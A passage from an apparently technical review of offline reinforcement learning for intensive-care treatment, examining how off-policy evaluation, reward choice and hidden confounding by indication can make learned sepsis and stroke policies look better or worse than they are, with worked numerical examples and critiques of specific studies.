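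The winners also changed with the reward. DQN won most often under the reward above. When the reward was survival alone, CQL won most often, and learned policies generally did better than the simple ones. With a reward based on organ failure, all the reinforcement learning methods won less often than the policy that copied clinicians. An evaluation in which random doses score higher than doctors' choices can't establish whether learned policies are useful.

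### When several methods agree

Many studies now report several estimates in the hope that they will confirm each other. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, uses a fitted patient model, FQE, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate to "triangulate policy value". But the doubly robust estimate reuses FQE's Q-values, and all four estimates depend on the same records.

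In the vasopressor example, the methods would agree perfectly. With one state and one decision, and with probabilities estimated from the same patients, importance sampling gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\pi(a_i)}{n_{a_i}/n}\,Y_i=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\bar Y_a$$

where $n_a$ is the number of patients who received action $a$, $Y_i$ is a patient's outcome and $\bar Y_a$ is the survival rate among patients who received $a$. The right-hand side is also the FQE estimate. The gaps in the doubly robust formula then average zero for each action, so that method gives the same answer. All three value the policy of withholding the drug at 1.00 because of the same five patients.

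All three methods assume that the recorded state explains the clinicians' choices, and this shared assumption matters even more than their shared patients. It would lead all three to make the same mistake in the example of patients who look gravely ill at the bedside. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) describes the assumption as likely to be false for sepsis treatment in MIMIC-III, because clinicians probably used information that the database lacks.

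Decisions to stop treatment are one example. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines policies that copy the withdrawal of treatment when patients move to comfort care. In the abstract published by AMIA, a medical informatics association, the paper argues that FQE cannot detect this copying. If the state doesn't show why treatment stopped, a policy could withdraw treatment from patients who were meant to keep receiving it and still score about the same as the clinicians.

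Disagreement between methods is more informative, since at least one must be wrong. In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues compared a learned sepsis policy with clinicians, random treatment and no treatment. The weighted doubly robust estimates put the learned policy above the clinicians, with a fairly narrow range. When they used weighted per-decision importance sampling, which has no fitted model, the range widened and the advantage disappeared. The researchers think the doubly robust estimate was too high because its fitted model was too optimistic.

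### Choosing the highest score

Even an evaluation method that is right on average will overrate the policy that scores highest. Suppose researchers score 96 policies that would each save 77% of patients, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 84.5%, a false gain of more than seven points. In practice, policies trained on the same data make similar choices, so their errors tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the false gain would be a little over three points, still enough to look like a worthwhile improvement.

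Importance sampling also allows a more direct kind of overfitting. Suppose a policy copies the clinicians except that it makes one different choice for each patient who died. Those patients get a weight of zero, and weighted importance sampling estimates that everyone survives. With dozens of measurements per patient, almost every state is unique, so a flexible algorithm trained to maximize the score could learn something close to this policy, and its apparent benefit would disappear on new patients.

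The standard precaution is to divide patients into three groups, one for learning policies, one for choosing between them and one for scoring the chosen policy. Selection then doesn't inflate the final score, provided that researchers use the third group only once. But dividing the patients leaves fewer in each group. Halving the 3,855 patients in the sepsis evaluation would reduce an effective sample size of, say, 30 to about 15.

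Choosing a reward, an evaluation method or a patient group after seeing the results inflates scores in the same way. Luo and colleagues highlight a group of patients whose health was improving rapidly but was variable. In this group, CQL had an estimated value of −1.90, while the clinicians' recorded average was −3.41. They see this as a sign that reinforcement learning may help particular kinds of patient. But this was one of 12 groups, and in the same group the doubly robust method gave the top rank to a policy of giving everyone the maximum dose.

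## What happens when clinicians knew things the record does not?

*When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care* explains that, in intensive care, confounding by indication can create a link between treatment and death that is due entirely to how ill the patients were.

### A treatment that appears to triple deaths

Consider a more extreme version of the earlier bedside example. In one recorded state, half of the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Clinicians can tell them apart, but the data cannot. A treatment cuts deaths from 60% to 50% in the severe group and from 10% to 5% in the mild group. Clinicians give it to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. With 2,000 patients, the results are:

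| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 450 | 100 | 60 |
| Mild | 100 | 5 | 900 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 455 (45.5%) | 1,000 | 150 (15%) |

The database contains only the bottom row, where treated patients die three times as often as untreated ones. But if everyone were treated, 27.5% of patients would die, compared with 35% if no one were. An algorithm that learns from the bottom row will withhold the treatment and predict that 15% of patients will die. In fact 35% would die, more than the 30.25% who die under the clinicians' care.

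Without treatment, 55% of the treated patients would have died, a death rate 40 percentage points higher than that of the untreated patients. The treatment lowered the treated patients' death rate by 9.5 points, leaving a difference of 30.5 points that looks like harm from the treatment.

No analysis of the bottom row can reveal the mistake, because the records would look the same if severity made no difference and the treatment really did triple the death rate. In that case, treating everyone would result in 45.5% of patients dying instead of 27.5%.

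A beneficial treatment can still look harmful when the record includes partial information about severity. Suppose the hospital adds a severity flag that is correct for 95% of severely ill patients and 95% of mildly ill ones. Among patients flagged as severe, 49.7% of the treated and 43.9% of the untreated die, compared with 19.5% and 10.3% among the others. The treatment still looks harmful in both groups because clinicians' judgment is better than the flag. About a third of the flagged patients they left untreated were only mildly ill and had been misclassified. The flag would have to be right about 99% of the time before the treatment looked beneficial in both groups.

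### Sepsis policies that favour less treatment

The same bias can arise when the algorithm's states leave out information that the database contains. This explains the bias towards inaction that *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* found in 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. When the researchers grouped patients into states by the ordinary similarity of their measurements, some states mixed patients in septic shock with healthier patients, who had received much lower doses of vasopressors.

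To reduce the bias, the researchers gave more weight to measurements closely related to treatment, diagnosis and death, then regrouped the patients into 200 states. Vasopressor doses within each state became much more alike, which suggests that the new states captured more of what clinicians had responded to.

Some bias probably remained. Even with the new states, the estimated value of the clinicians' policy was not significantly different from that of giving no vasopressors and almost no fluid. Treating septic shock is unlikely to achieve so little. The learned policy also rejected 69.9% of the clinicians' recorded actions with 99% confidence, but that confidence level covers only sampling error. According to the paper, its method of repeatedly resampling patients cannot detect biases in the data.

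Learned policies don't always favour less treatment. This one gave the highest fluid volumes to patients in septic shock more often than clinicians did. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) found that another sepsis policy tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, possibly because few patients had received them.

Hidden reasons can also make a treatment look better than it is. For example, when clinicians withdraw vasopressors for comfort care, stopping the drug can look fatal and continuing it can look protective. According to *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, studies have found that clinicians withdraw life-sustaining treatment from between 0% and 84% of patients who die in intensive care. A sepsis database may therefore contain biases in both directions, and it is hard to tell which is larger without a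 record of the goals of care.

### When treatment changes the signs that guide it

In sepsis, blood pressure is both a result of earlier treatment and a reason for later treatment, a pattern statisticians call *treatment-confounder feedback*. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives another example from HIV care. Before 2016, doctors started antiretroviral drugs only after a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold, and the drugs then raised the count.

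To add this to the example, suppose clinicians first give an early treatment to half of the patients, chosen at random. The treatment lowers the share who are severely ill at the second decision from 50% to 30% and has no other effect. The second decision works as before. The table compares the true death rate under each plan with the death rate among patients whose recorded treatment matches that plan.

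| Early treatment | Late treatment | Deaths if everyone followed the plan | Deaths among matching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35% | 15% |
| No | Yes | 27.5% | 45.5% |
| Yes | No | 25% | 12.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.5% | 40.7% |

Suppose first that the database records severity at the second decision. Ordinary adjustment, which compares patients of equal severity, correctly estimates the late treatment's effect but finds no benefit from the early treatment. The early treatment works by making fewer patients severely ill, and comparing patients of equal severity removes that effect. Leaving severity out of the analysis makes the late treatment falsely appear harmful again.

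Adjusting for severity can cause a further error if something unrecorded, such as a resistant infection, makes patients more likely both to become severely ill and to die. Patients who become severely ill despite early treatment are then more likely to have a resistant infection than those who become severely ill without early treatment. Early treatment could therefore look harmful when patients of equal severity are compared.

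The *g-formula*, which Robins developed in the 1980s, avoids both errors. For two decisions,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a_0,a_1)]=\sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y\mid A_0=a_0,\,Z=z,\,A_1=a_1]\;P(Z=z\mid A_0=a_0)$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the early and late treatments, $Z$ is severity at the second decision and $Y$ is death. The first factor compares late treatments among patients of equal severity. The second weights each level of severity by how common it is after the early treatment, whatever clinicians did next. For patients who get both treatments, this gives 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%, which is correct.

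Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2017), in *An Introduction to G Methods*, work through a similar case with a million imaginary HIV patients. Always treating them raises the average CD4 count by 50 cells per cubic millimetre compared with never treating them. A regression that ignored viral load at the second decision estimated 60.9, one that adjusted for it estimated 42.6, and the g-formula gave 50.0. Their example includes an unrecorded cause of both viral load and CD4 count, but this cause does not bias the g-formula estimate because it affects treatment only through viral load, which is recorded.

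With more decisions, the g-formula becomes a series of nested averages, as *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* shows. Computing these from the last decision back to the first is the same as solving the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the two match exactly when the state contains the full recorded history, the final outcome is the only reward, and there is no discounting. Reinforcement learning therefore already handles treatment-confounder feedback, as long as its states contain the signs that guided clinicians.

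If the database lacks severity, an analyst cannot calculate either factor. The only available average is the death rate among patients who received the same treatments, and clinicians' choices have already sorted those patients by severity. After early treatment, 30% of patients are severely ill, but severely ill patients make up only 4.5% of those who then go without the late treatment. The table therefore shows a death rate of 12.3% for that plan instead of 25%.

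An algorithm trained without data on severity would choose this plan. Its early recommendation would be correct, but its late one would be wrong. The death rate under its policy would still be slightly lower than the clinicians' overall rate of 26.1%, so even a successful trial would not show that the late recommendation was sound. Giving both treatments would lower the death rate to 18.5%.

The bias also spreads to the early decision, even though clinicians made it at random. When the algorithm works backwards, it assumes that nobody gets the late treatment, and compares a death rate of 15% without the early treatment to 12.3% with it. The early treatment then appears to prevent 2.7 deaths per 100 patients. It actually prevents 10 without the late treatment and 9 with it.

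Longer treatment can increase the uncertainty. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) proved that two decision problems can produce identical data, however many patients are included, even though a new policy's value differs between them by $2\varepsilon H$. $H$ is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ reflects how strongly the hidden factor influenced clinicians. In their most extreme case, 14 steps could produce a difference of 13.9 out of a possible 14.

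They also found that fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) can fail because of a lasting hidden factor, such as a genetic condition, that clinicians never took into account. Such a factor violates the Markov property rather than exchangeability, because past states then contain information about the patient's future that the present state lacks.

### An apparent gain in stroke care

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, a 2026 study of a Korean stroke registry, shows how a small apparent improvement can depend on the choice of reward. Kihun Rhee of the medical AI company JLK analysed 44,894 patients admitted to 20 hospitals after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The algorithms chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots and lower cholesterol, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The state contained 421 features.

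The main outcome was the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Rhee divided the score by six and reversed its sign, so that better outcomes earned higher rewards. One point on the scale therefore equals about 0.167 units of reward. The standard reward also included a penalty for death, a bonus for a very good recovery and a small reward for early improvement.

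Rhee tested five families of algorithm: CQL, BCQ, IQL, behaviour cloning and Decision Transformer, which treats choosing actions as predicting the next item in a sequence. None showed evidence of improving on doctors under a common reward. IQL scored significantly lower than doctors, and FQE was not available for Decision Transformer. Rhee designed 14 rewards, eight of them preliminary. The main comparisons between rewards used only CQL with one penalty strength, so they give little evidence of how the other algorithms would respond.

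One reward added a penalty if a patient's condition worsened markedly within 72 hours. To remove the effect of baseline prognosis, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from 743 features available before treatment, and used the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes as the reward. The model explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The table shows the gain over doctors estimated by FQE.

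| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Standard, with penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| Prognosis removed from final outcome, no worsening penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 |
| Prognosis removed from final outcome, worsening penalty unchanged | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

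The gain of 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) remained significant after correction for 14 rewards, but it equals only about 6% of one point on the Rankin scale. Removing prognosis from both parts of the reward reduced the gain to 0.0025, which is not significantly different from zero. For one-year outcomes in 35,744 patients, the same change turned a gain of 0.0133 into a loss of 0.0004.

Rhee attributes 218.6% of the fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025 to prognosis in the final outcome. The percentage exceeds 100 because removing prognosis from the final outcome first lowers the estimate to −0.0065, and then removing it from the worsening penalty raises the estimate to 0.0025. The percentage depends on the order of these steps. Rhee's reported average effects imply that if prognosis were removed from the worsening penalty first, the final outcome would account for a little under half of the fall. Treating 218.6%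 as the share of the gain that confounding caused is therefore misleading.

The registry also contains a more familiar case of confounding by indication. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, the rate of recurrence of any kind was about one percentage point higher in those on anticoagulants. Rhee does not conclude that anticoagulants cause strokes. The patients who received them had suffered more severe strokes (an average of 6.8 on a standard severity score, compared with 4.2), and the comparison group had only 527 patients.

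### An E-value of 18.37

Before removing prognosis, Rhee checked how strong hidden confounding would have to be to explain the gain of 0.0101. Rhee used the *E-value*, which *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced for studies that compare treated and untreated patients. The E-value is the minimum strength of association, as a risk ratio, that a confounder would need with both treatment and outcome to fully explain an observed result.

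The calculation starts with the most that a confounder could distort a risk ratio. If $R_T$ measures how unevenly the confounder is spread between treated and untreated patients, and $R_Y$ measures how strongly it is related to the outcome, the largest possible distortion is

$$B=\frac{R_T\,R_Y}{R_T+R_Y-1}$$

Setting both strengths to the same value $E$, and $B$ to the observed risk ratio $RR$, gives

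$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

VanderWeele and Ding calculate an E-value of about 7.3 for a study in which infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed infants. A confounder such as smoking could explain the whole result if it were associated with both feeding and death by a factor of 7.3 each, but not if both associations were weaker.

An E-value is reassuring only if confounders that strong are unlikely. In the one-step example, the risk ratio is 45.5/15, about 3.0, and the E-value is 5.5. Severe illness is nine times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and it raises the risk of death by up to a factor of ten. Both associations can exceed the E-value, so severity is strong enough to make a helpful treatment look harmful. VanderWeele and Ding say that twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common in biomedical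 research, but severity in critically ill patients can have a much larger effect.

Rhee reports bias despite an E-value of 18.37, which seems to rule out all but extremely strong confounding. Rhee argues that the E-value did not reveal the bias because E-values concern factors outside the data, whereas this bias came from recorded severity within the reward. That explanation is too narrow, since VanderWeele and Ding designed the measure for "unmeasured or uncontrolled confounding", which includes recorded severity that an analysis fails to adjust for.

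A more basic problem is how Rhee calculated the risk ratio. The study divides the estimated gain by its standard error and takes the exponential. For the gain of 0.0101, this gives a risk ratio of about 9.4, although the gain is only 6% of a Rankin point. The risk ratio therefore depends on the precision of the estimate as well as its size. If Rhee had counted all 15 test runs as independent instead of three, the same gain would have had an E-value of 302. VanderWeele and Ding stress that collecting more data cannot by itself make the E-value of an estimate arbitrarily large.

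For continuous outcomes, they suggest an approximate risk ratio of $e^{0.91d}$, where $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The standard deviation of the Rankin score in the registry was 1.7 points, or 0.28 in units of the reward, so $d$ is about 0.036. This gives a risk ratio of 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. The E-value is rough because the reward had other parts and the comparison is between two policies, not between treated and untreated patients. Even so, it suggests that a very weak confounder could explain the gain. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably too high, but presents 18.37 as a check that the result passed.

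### Is "reward-embedded confounding" a separate bias?

Almost every clinical outcome reflects how ill patients were at the start as well as how well treatment worked. Rhee uses the term *reward-embedded confounding* for a reward with this property. But sicker patients die more often in randomised trials too, and this does not bias the comparison between treatments.

Nor should it bias a comparison between policies if the evaluation adjusts properly for severity. Let $f(X)$ be the prognosis predicted from baseline features $X$. If the learned policy $\pi$ and the doctors' policy $\mu$ treat the same patients, then

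$$\mathbb{E}[Y(\pi)-f(X)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(\mu)-f(X)]=\mathbb{E}[Y(\pi)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(\mu)]$$

Subtracting the prognosis cannot change the true difference between two fixed policies, because the prognosis cancels out. If the estimated difference changes, the change must have another cause.

Several explanations are possible in the stroke study. The prognosis model used 743 features while the policy's state had only 421, so the state may have lacked some information about severity. FQE may also have failed to learn how the features in the state affected outcomes. Rhee also trained a new policy for each reward, and removing prognosis also removed the standard reward's extra terms for death and good recovery, so the estimates don't all describe the same policy or goal.

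A second analysis in the study points to poor adjustment. Rhee fitted one model to patients who received statins, which lower cholesterol, and another to those who did not, then compared their predictions. Subtracting prognosis reduced the estimated benefit of statins by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088. Both models' inputs already included 719 of the 743 features in the prognosis model, so subtracting prognosis should have changed little if they had fitted well. Only 4,403 patients went without statins, which left little data for the second model.

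Rhee also argues that the bias is distinctive because it makes a learned policy look good, while confounding by indication usually makes treatment look harmful. In the one-step example, these are the same error, because a policy that withholds treatment looks good when the treatment looks harmful. The causal diagram in Rhee's appendix is also the standard one for confounding, with baseline severity affecting both treatment and outcome. The term is a useful reminder to check rewards, but incomplete adjustment for recorded severity better explains the evidence.

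Removing prognosis from the reward can detect this problem, but it does not correctly estimate the treatment's effect. The table shows this method applied to the one-step example, where treating everyone truly lowers the death rate by 7.5 percentage points. The predicted prognosis is the average death rate at each level of severity under the clinicians' care.

| Information about severity | Apparent effect on deaths | After subtracting prognosis |
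|---|---|---|
| In the state | −7.5 points | −7.5 points |
| In the database but not in the state | +30.5 points | −2.7 points |
| Not in the database | +30.5 points | +30.5 points |

In the middle row, subtraction reverses the false harm but finds only 36% of the true benefit. The prognosis model learned from patients whom clinicians had already treated, so its predictions absorb part of the treatment's effect. Most severe patients received the treatment, for example, which makes their predicted death rate 51% instead of the 60% they would face without it. The share of the effect that remains is

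$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T\mid X)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}=\frac{0.09}{0.25}=0.36$$

where $T$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. The share is small when severity largely determines who gets treated.

Rhee estimated that up to 27% of the effect of statins could be lost this way. Correcting for that would raise the gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, still less than 3% of a Rankin point. A fuller method, double machine learning, also subtracts the predicted probability of treatment. Rhee omitted that step because about 90% of patients received statins, which made the calculation unstable. Rhee describes the result as a diagnostic test.

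The negative estimate in the stroke study is another reason for caution. Removing prognosis from only the final outcome made the learned policy appear significantly worse than doctors. If this were a corrected effect, it would mean the policy harms patients, but the estimate became slightly positive when prognosis was also removed from the worsening penalty.

The last row of the table matters most for hidden confounding. A prognosis model can only subtract what it can predict using the database. If stroke doctors chose weaker treatment for patients who seemed frail, and frailty was not among the 743 features or closely related to any of them, the resulting bias would remain after every adjustment in the study.

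## Can hidden confounding be detected, bounded or corrected?

When a confounder is missing from the database, researchers can look for indirect signs of it, work out how much it could change a result, or try to reconstruct it from its effects on other recorded variables. Each approach requires assumptions about the confounder, and some of these assumptions contradict each other.

### Do treated and untreated patients match?

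A randomised trial produces groups with similar ages, blood pressures and laboratory results, apart from chance. In ordinary records, researchers try to create the same similarity, called *covariate balance*, by reweighting. Each patient gets a weight of 1 divided by the estimated probability of the treatment she received, given her recorded state. If those probabilities are right, the weighted averages of every recorded variable match:

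$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1(A=1)\,S}{\hat e(S)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1(A=0)\,S}{1-\hat e(S)}\right]$$

where $S$ is the recorded state, $A$ is 1 for treated patients and $\hat e(S)$ is the estimated probability of treatment.

In the earlier example with a severity flag that is right for 95% of patients, clinicians treated 86% of the patients flagged as severe and 14% of the others, so flagged patients make up 86% of the treated group and 14% of the untreated group. After weighting, they make up 50% of each group.

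Spear and colleagues applied this check to the standard sepsis problem. For a sequence of treatments, the weight is 1 divided by the product of the treatment probabilities at each step. For each recorded variable, they compared patients who had received different sequences and divided the difference in weighted averages by a measure of its noise. Researchers commonly accept a ratio below 0.25 as reasonable balance, but with all 25 treatments the typical ratio was around 1.

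They also counted the steps at which weighting at least improved balance compared with no weighting, which is a much easier standard. They repeated the count with five fluid levels as the only actions, and with shorter stays. These are the results on patients held back from training:

| Maximum number of steps | Steps improved, 25 treatments | Steps improved, 5 fluid levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
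| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 13 | 2 | 4 |
| 18 | 2 | 4 |

Reducing the number of actions helped more than reducing the number of steps. Over three steps, there are 15,625 possible sequences with 25 treatments, nearly as many as there were patients in the AI Clinician study, but only 125 with five fluid levels. The clinicians' choices were also easier to predict with five levels, so sample size may not explain the whole difference. Shortening the stays added a step in two cases and otherwise made no difference. The analysis used only two random splits of the data, so a change of one step could be due to chance.

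The usual ways of limiting extreme weights made the results look better than they were. When Spear and colleagues capped the weights, or divided them by their total as weighted importance sampling does, balance seemed to improve throughout the stay. But after enough steps almost every weight reaches the cap, so the check compares groups that are effectively unweighted. Dividing by the total has a similar effect once each sequence has only one or two patients.

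### Biased studies or a faulty check?

Spear and colleagues say their results could mean that existing sepsis studies are biased, because of hidden confounding or a poor model of clinicians' choices, or that the check is too noisy to assess such long sequences. They argue that nobody can call the studies statistically robust in either case.

The evidence for bias is weak, partly because the paper calculates the ratio by dividing by the standard error of the difference, which shrinks as the sample grows. The 0.25 threshold comes from studies that divide by the variation between patients, and the paper acknowledges that it may not carry over. Even if two groups matched perfectly, chance alone would make their ratio average about 0.8, so a typical value around 1 is little evidence of bias.

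The check has a second problem at every step after the first. It requires patients with different treatment histories to have the same average state, but earlier treatment is supposed to change the state. In the earlier two-step example, the early treatment was assigned at random and cut the share of severely ill patients from 50% to 30%. The check would show a 20-point imbalance in severity even though the early decision was not confounded. A fairer version would compare patients who had the same earlier treatments and differed only in the latest one.

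Noise also affects the check. When Spear and colleagues cut the training data to the size of the test data, weighting improved balance for no more steps than in the test data. Their results are therefore better evidence of the check's limits than of bias in sepsis studies.

### Why balance cannot reveal a missing variable

Spear and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, if the model of clinicians' choices is flexible enough, "covariate balance is entirely a test of hidden confounding".

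The severity flag is a counterexample. Weighting balances the flag at 50% in both groups, but the flag misses some of what clinicians saw. After weighting, 66% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 34% of untreated patients. The weighted death rates are 34.6% with treatment and 27.1% without it, so treatment appears to raise the death rate by 7.5 percentage points when it actually lowers it by 7.5.

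The same thing happens with any set of recorded variables $X$. If $e(X)$ is the true share of patients with those values who got the treatment, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1(A=1)\,X}{e(X)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[X\,\frac{P(A=1\mid X)}{e(X)}\right]=\mathbb{E}[X]$$

and the untreated group gives $\mathbb{E}[X]$ as well. Nothing in this calculation depends on the hidden factor. The argument that Spear and colleagues give checks balance on the full set of confounders, including the missing one, and nobody can do that with a variable they don't have.

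So checking balance mainly tests the model of clinicians' choices. It can also expose a confounder that is in the database but not in the state. An analyst who left the severity flag out of the state could still compare how often it occurs in each group, and would find 86% against 14%.

### Traces of a lasting hidden factor

A hidden factor that persists, such as frailty, can leave traces over time. If clinicians treat frail patients cautiously, a patient's earlier treatments contain information about her frailty.

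David Bruns-Smith and Angela Zhou use this idea in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*. They predict each patient's next state from her present state and treatment, then add the previous step and see whether the prediction improves. A clear improvement means the recorded state violates the Markov property. They prove that, under certain conditions, the Markov property holds exactly when any hidden confounder is *memoryless*, meaning it has no link to the past beyond what the current recorded state shows. One condition is that different influences don't happen to cancel out in the clinicians' data.

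The test can therefore show what kind of hidden factor might be present, but not whether there is one. A patient's passing distress could affect both her treatment and her outcome at every step without causing the test to fail. A failure may only mean that the state leaves out useful history, which researchers can add, though this reduces coverage.

### Putting a limit on the hidden factor

If researchers cannot detect a hidden confounder, they can ask how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. *Sensitivity models* answer this by limiting how far a hidden factor $u$ can shift the odds of treatment. With $\mu(a\mid s)$ for the share of patients in state $s$ who received action $a$, and $\mu(a\mid s,u)$ for the share among those with a particular value of $u$, the limit is

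$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{\mu(a\mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\mu(a\mid s,u))}{\mu(a\mid s)\,/\,(1-\mu(a\mid s))}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

A $\Gamma$ of 1 means no hidden confounding. If clinicians treat half of the patients in a state, a $\Gamma$ of 1.5 allows the probability of treatment to range from 40% to 60% depending on the hidden factor. $\Gamma$ limits only the hidden factor's link with treatment, while the E-value also involves its link with the outcome.

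Under this limit, a recorded patient may represent more or fewer people than her usual weight implies, so her outcome can count for between $\mu+(1-\mu)/\Gamma$ and $\mu+\Gamma(1-\mu)$ times that weight, as long as the adjustments average 1. Giving the most weight to the deaths, and then to the survivors, produces the highest and lowest estimates of the death rate. The table shows this range for the earlier example in which the treatment appeared to triple deaths.

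| $\Gamma$ | Deaths if everyone were treated | Deaths if no one were treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 37.9% to 54.6% | 12.5% to 18.8% |
| 3 | 30.3% to 63.7% | 10% to 30% |
| 9 | 25.3% to 69.7% | 8.3% to 52.8% |
| True rate | 27.5% | 35% |

The treatment looks harmful for any $\Gamma$ up to about 3, but severity in this example has a $\Gamma$ of 9, because clinicians treat severely ill patients at odds of 9 to 1 and patients overall at odds of 1 to 1. At a $\Gamma$ of 9, the ranges contain the true rates but overlap too much to show which choice is better.

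The data can't determine the right value of $\Gamma$. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest removing one recorded variable at a time and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. If smoking is the strongest recorded influence and shifts the odds threefold, a researcher might argue that no hidden variable has a stronger influence. That is a judgment about the disease and can be wrong. In the severity flag example, the flag shifts the odds by a factor of about 6, but true severity shifts them by a factor of 55 for the patients the flag misclassifies. Ranges based on a $\Gamma$ of 6 would still contain the true death rates in this example, but the assumption behind them would be false.

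### Small influences over 18 decisions

A hidden confounder with a modest influence on each decision can have a very large effect over a whole stay, because importance sampling multiplies the weights from all the steps. If $\Gamma$ is 1.5 at each of 18 steps, the weight for the whole stay can be too small by a factor of up to $1.5^{18}$, or about 1,500.

That figure is an upper limit that applies when every recorded treatment was rare. If clinicians chose each recorded treatment half the time, the factor per step is 1.25 and the total is 56. If they chose each one 4% of the time, as when picking evenly among 25 treatments, the total is about 1,160. If they chose each one 90% of the time, the total is 2.4. A policy that stays close to common practice is therefore less exposed to hidden confounding, and it is also easier to score.

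Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give an example in which the treatment has no effect. Half of the patients have a hidden advantage that guarantees a good outcome, and the others always do badly. The paper defines $\Gamma$ slightly differently, by comparing two patients with the same record instead of one patient with the average. With this $\Gamma$ at 1.5, clinicians treat 55% of the advantaged patients and 45% of the others at each step. After 18 steps, 97.5% of patients who were treated every time have good outcomes, compared with 2.5% of those who were never treated. Off-policy evaluation would therefore make a useless treatment look almost always decisive, even with unlimited data.

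### When does the hidden factor act?

To get useful ranges over many steps, researchers have to restrict when the hidden factor acts or how it changes.

Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden confounding affects a single decision at a known time. Their example is whether to give antibiotics when a sepsis patient arrives. An undiagnosed heart condition may delay the sepsis diagnosis, and therefore the antibiotics, and also worsen the outcome. They assume that after this decision, a trained team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

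A crude lower bound then divides every good result by $\Gamma$ and multiplies every bad one by it. Namkoong and colleagues get a tighter bound by requiring the adjustments to average 1. They fit a prediction of the outcome that counts overestimates $\Gamma$ times as heavily as underestimates, which pulls the prediction down towards the worst case. In a sepsis simulator with the true $\Gamma$ set to 5, they compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the first step. With the tighter method, the ranges for the two policies stayed separate until the assumed $\Gamma$ reached 5.6, so antibiotics still came out better at the true value, whereas the crude method's ranges overlapped from 1.75.

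The simulated clinicians ignored the hidden factor after the first step, as the method requires, but real clinicians may not. For instance, decisions to withdraw treatment come late in a stay and often depend on goals of care that the database doesn't record. Namkoong and colleagues also found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps because too few patients matched the policies.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) allows hidden confounding at every step but assumes that past treatment does not influence the hidden factor. Kallus and Zhou warn that without some such restriction, an analyst might have to be "infinitely conservative". Their method searches all the ways a new policy could change how often patients visit each state, given the data and the chosen $\Gamma$, to find a range for the policy's value.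 They prove that this range is *sharp*, meaning that no narrower range is guaranteed to contain the true value under the same assumptions. The calculation is hard even for small problems, and they demonstrated it only on simple simulations. The method also estimates an average over an endless process, which fits a chronic disease better than a 72-hour stay.

Kallus and Zhou say that their assumption covers factors fixed from the start, such as socioeconomic status. In a later paper, Bruns-Smith and Zhou count lasting factors as memoryless only if the recorded state contains good proxies for them. Frailty might qualify if the state includes age, other illnesses and regular assessments of what the patient can do, but socioeconomic status probably would not. The stricter view is safer because a lasting factor usually affects which states a patient reaches, and may do so differently under each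 policy.

With memoryless confounders, the worst case can go directly into the Bellman equation. At each step, Bruns-Smith and Zhou replace the average future value with a mixture:

$$Q(s,a)=\alpha\,\times\,(\text{average value})\;+\;(1-\alpha)\,\times\,(\text{average of the worst }\tfrac{1}{1+\Gamma}\text{ of values})$$

where $\alpha=\mu+(1-\mu)/\Gamma$. For the treated patients in the table, a $\Gamma$ of 1.5 makes $\alpha$ 0.83, and the worst 40% of patients all died. The lower bound on survival is therefore 0.83 × 54.5%, or 45.4%, which matches the upper limit of 54.6% for deaths.

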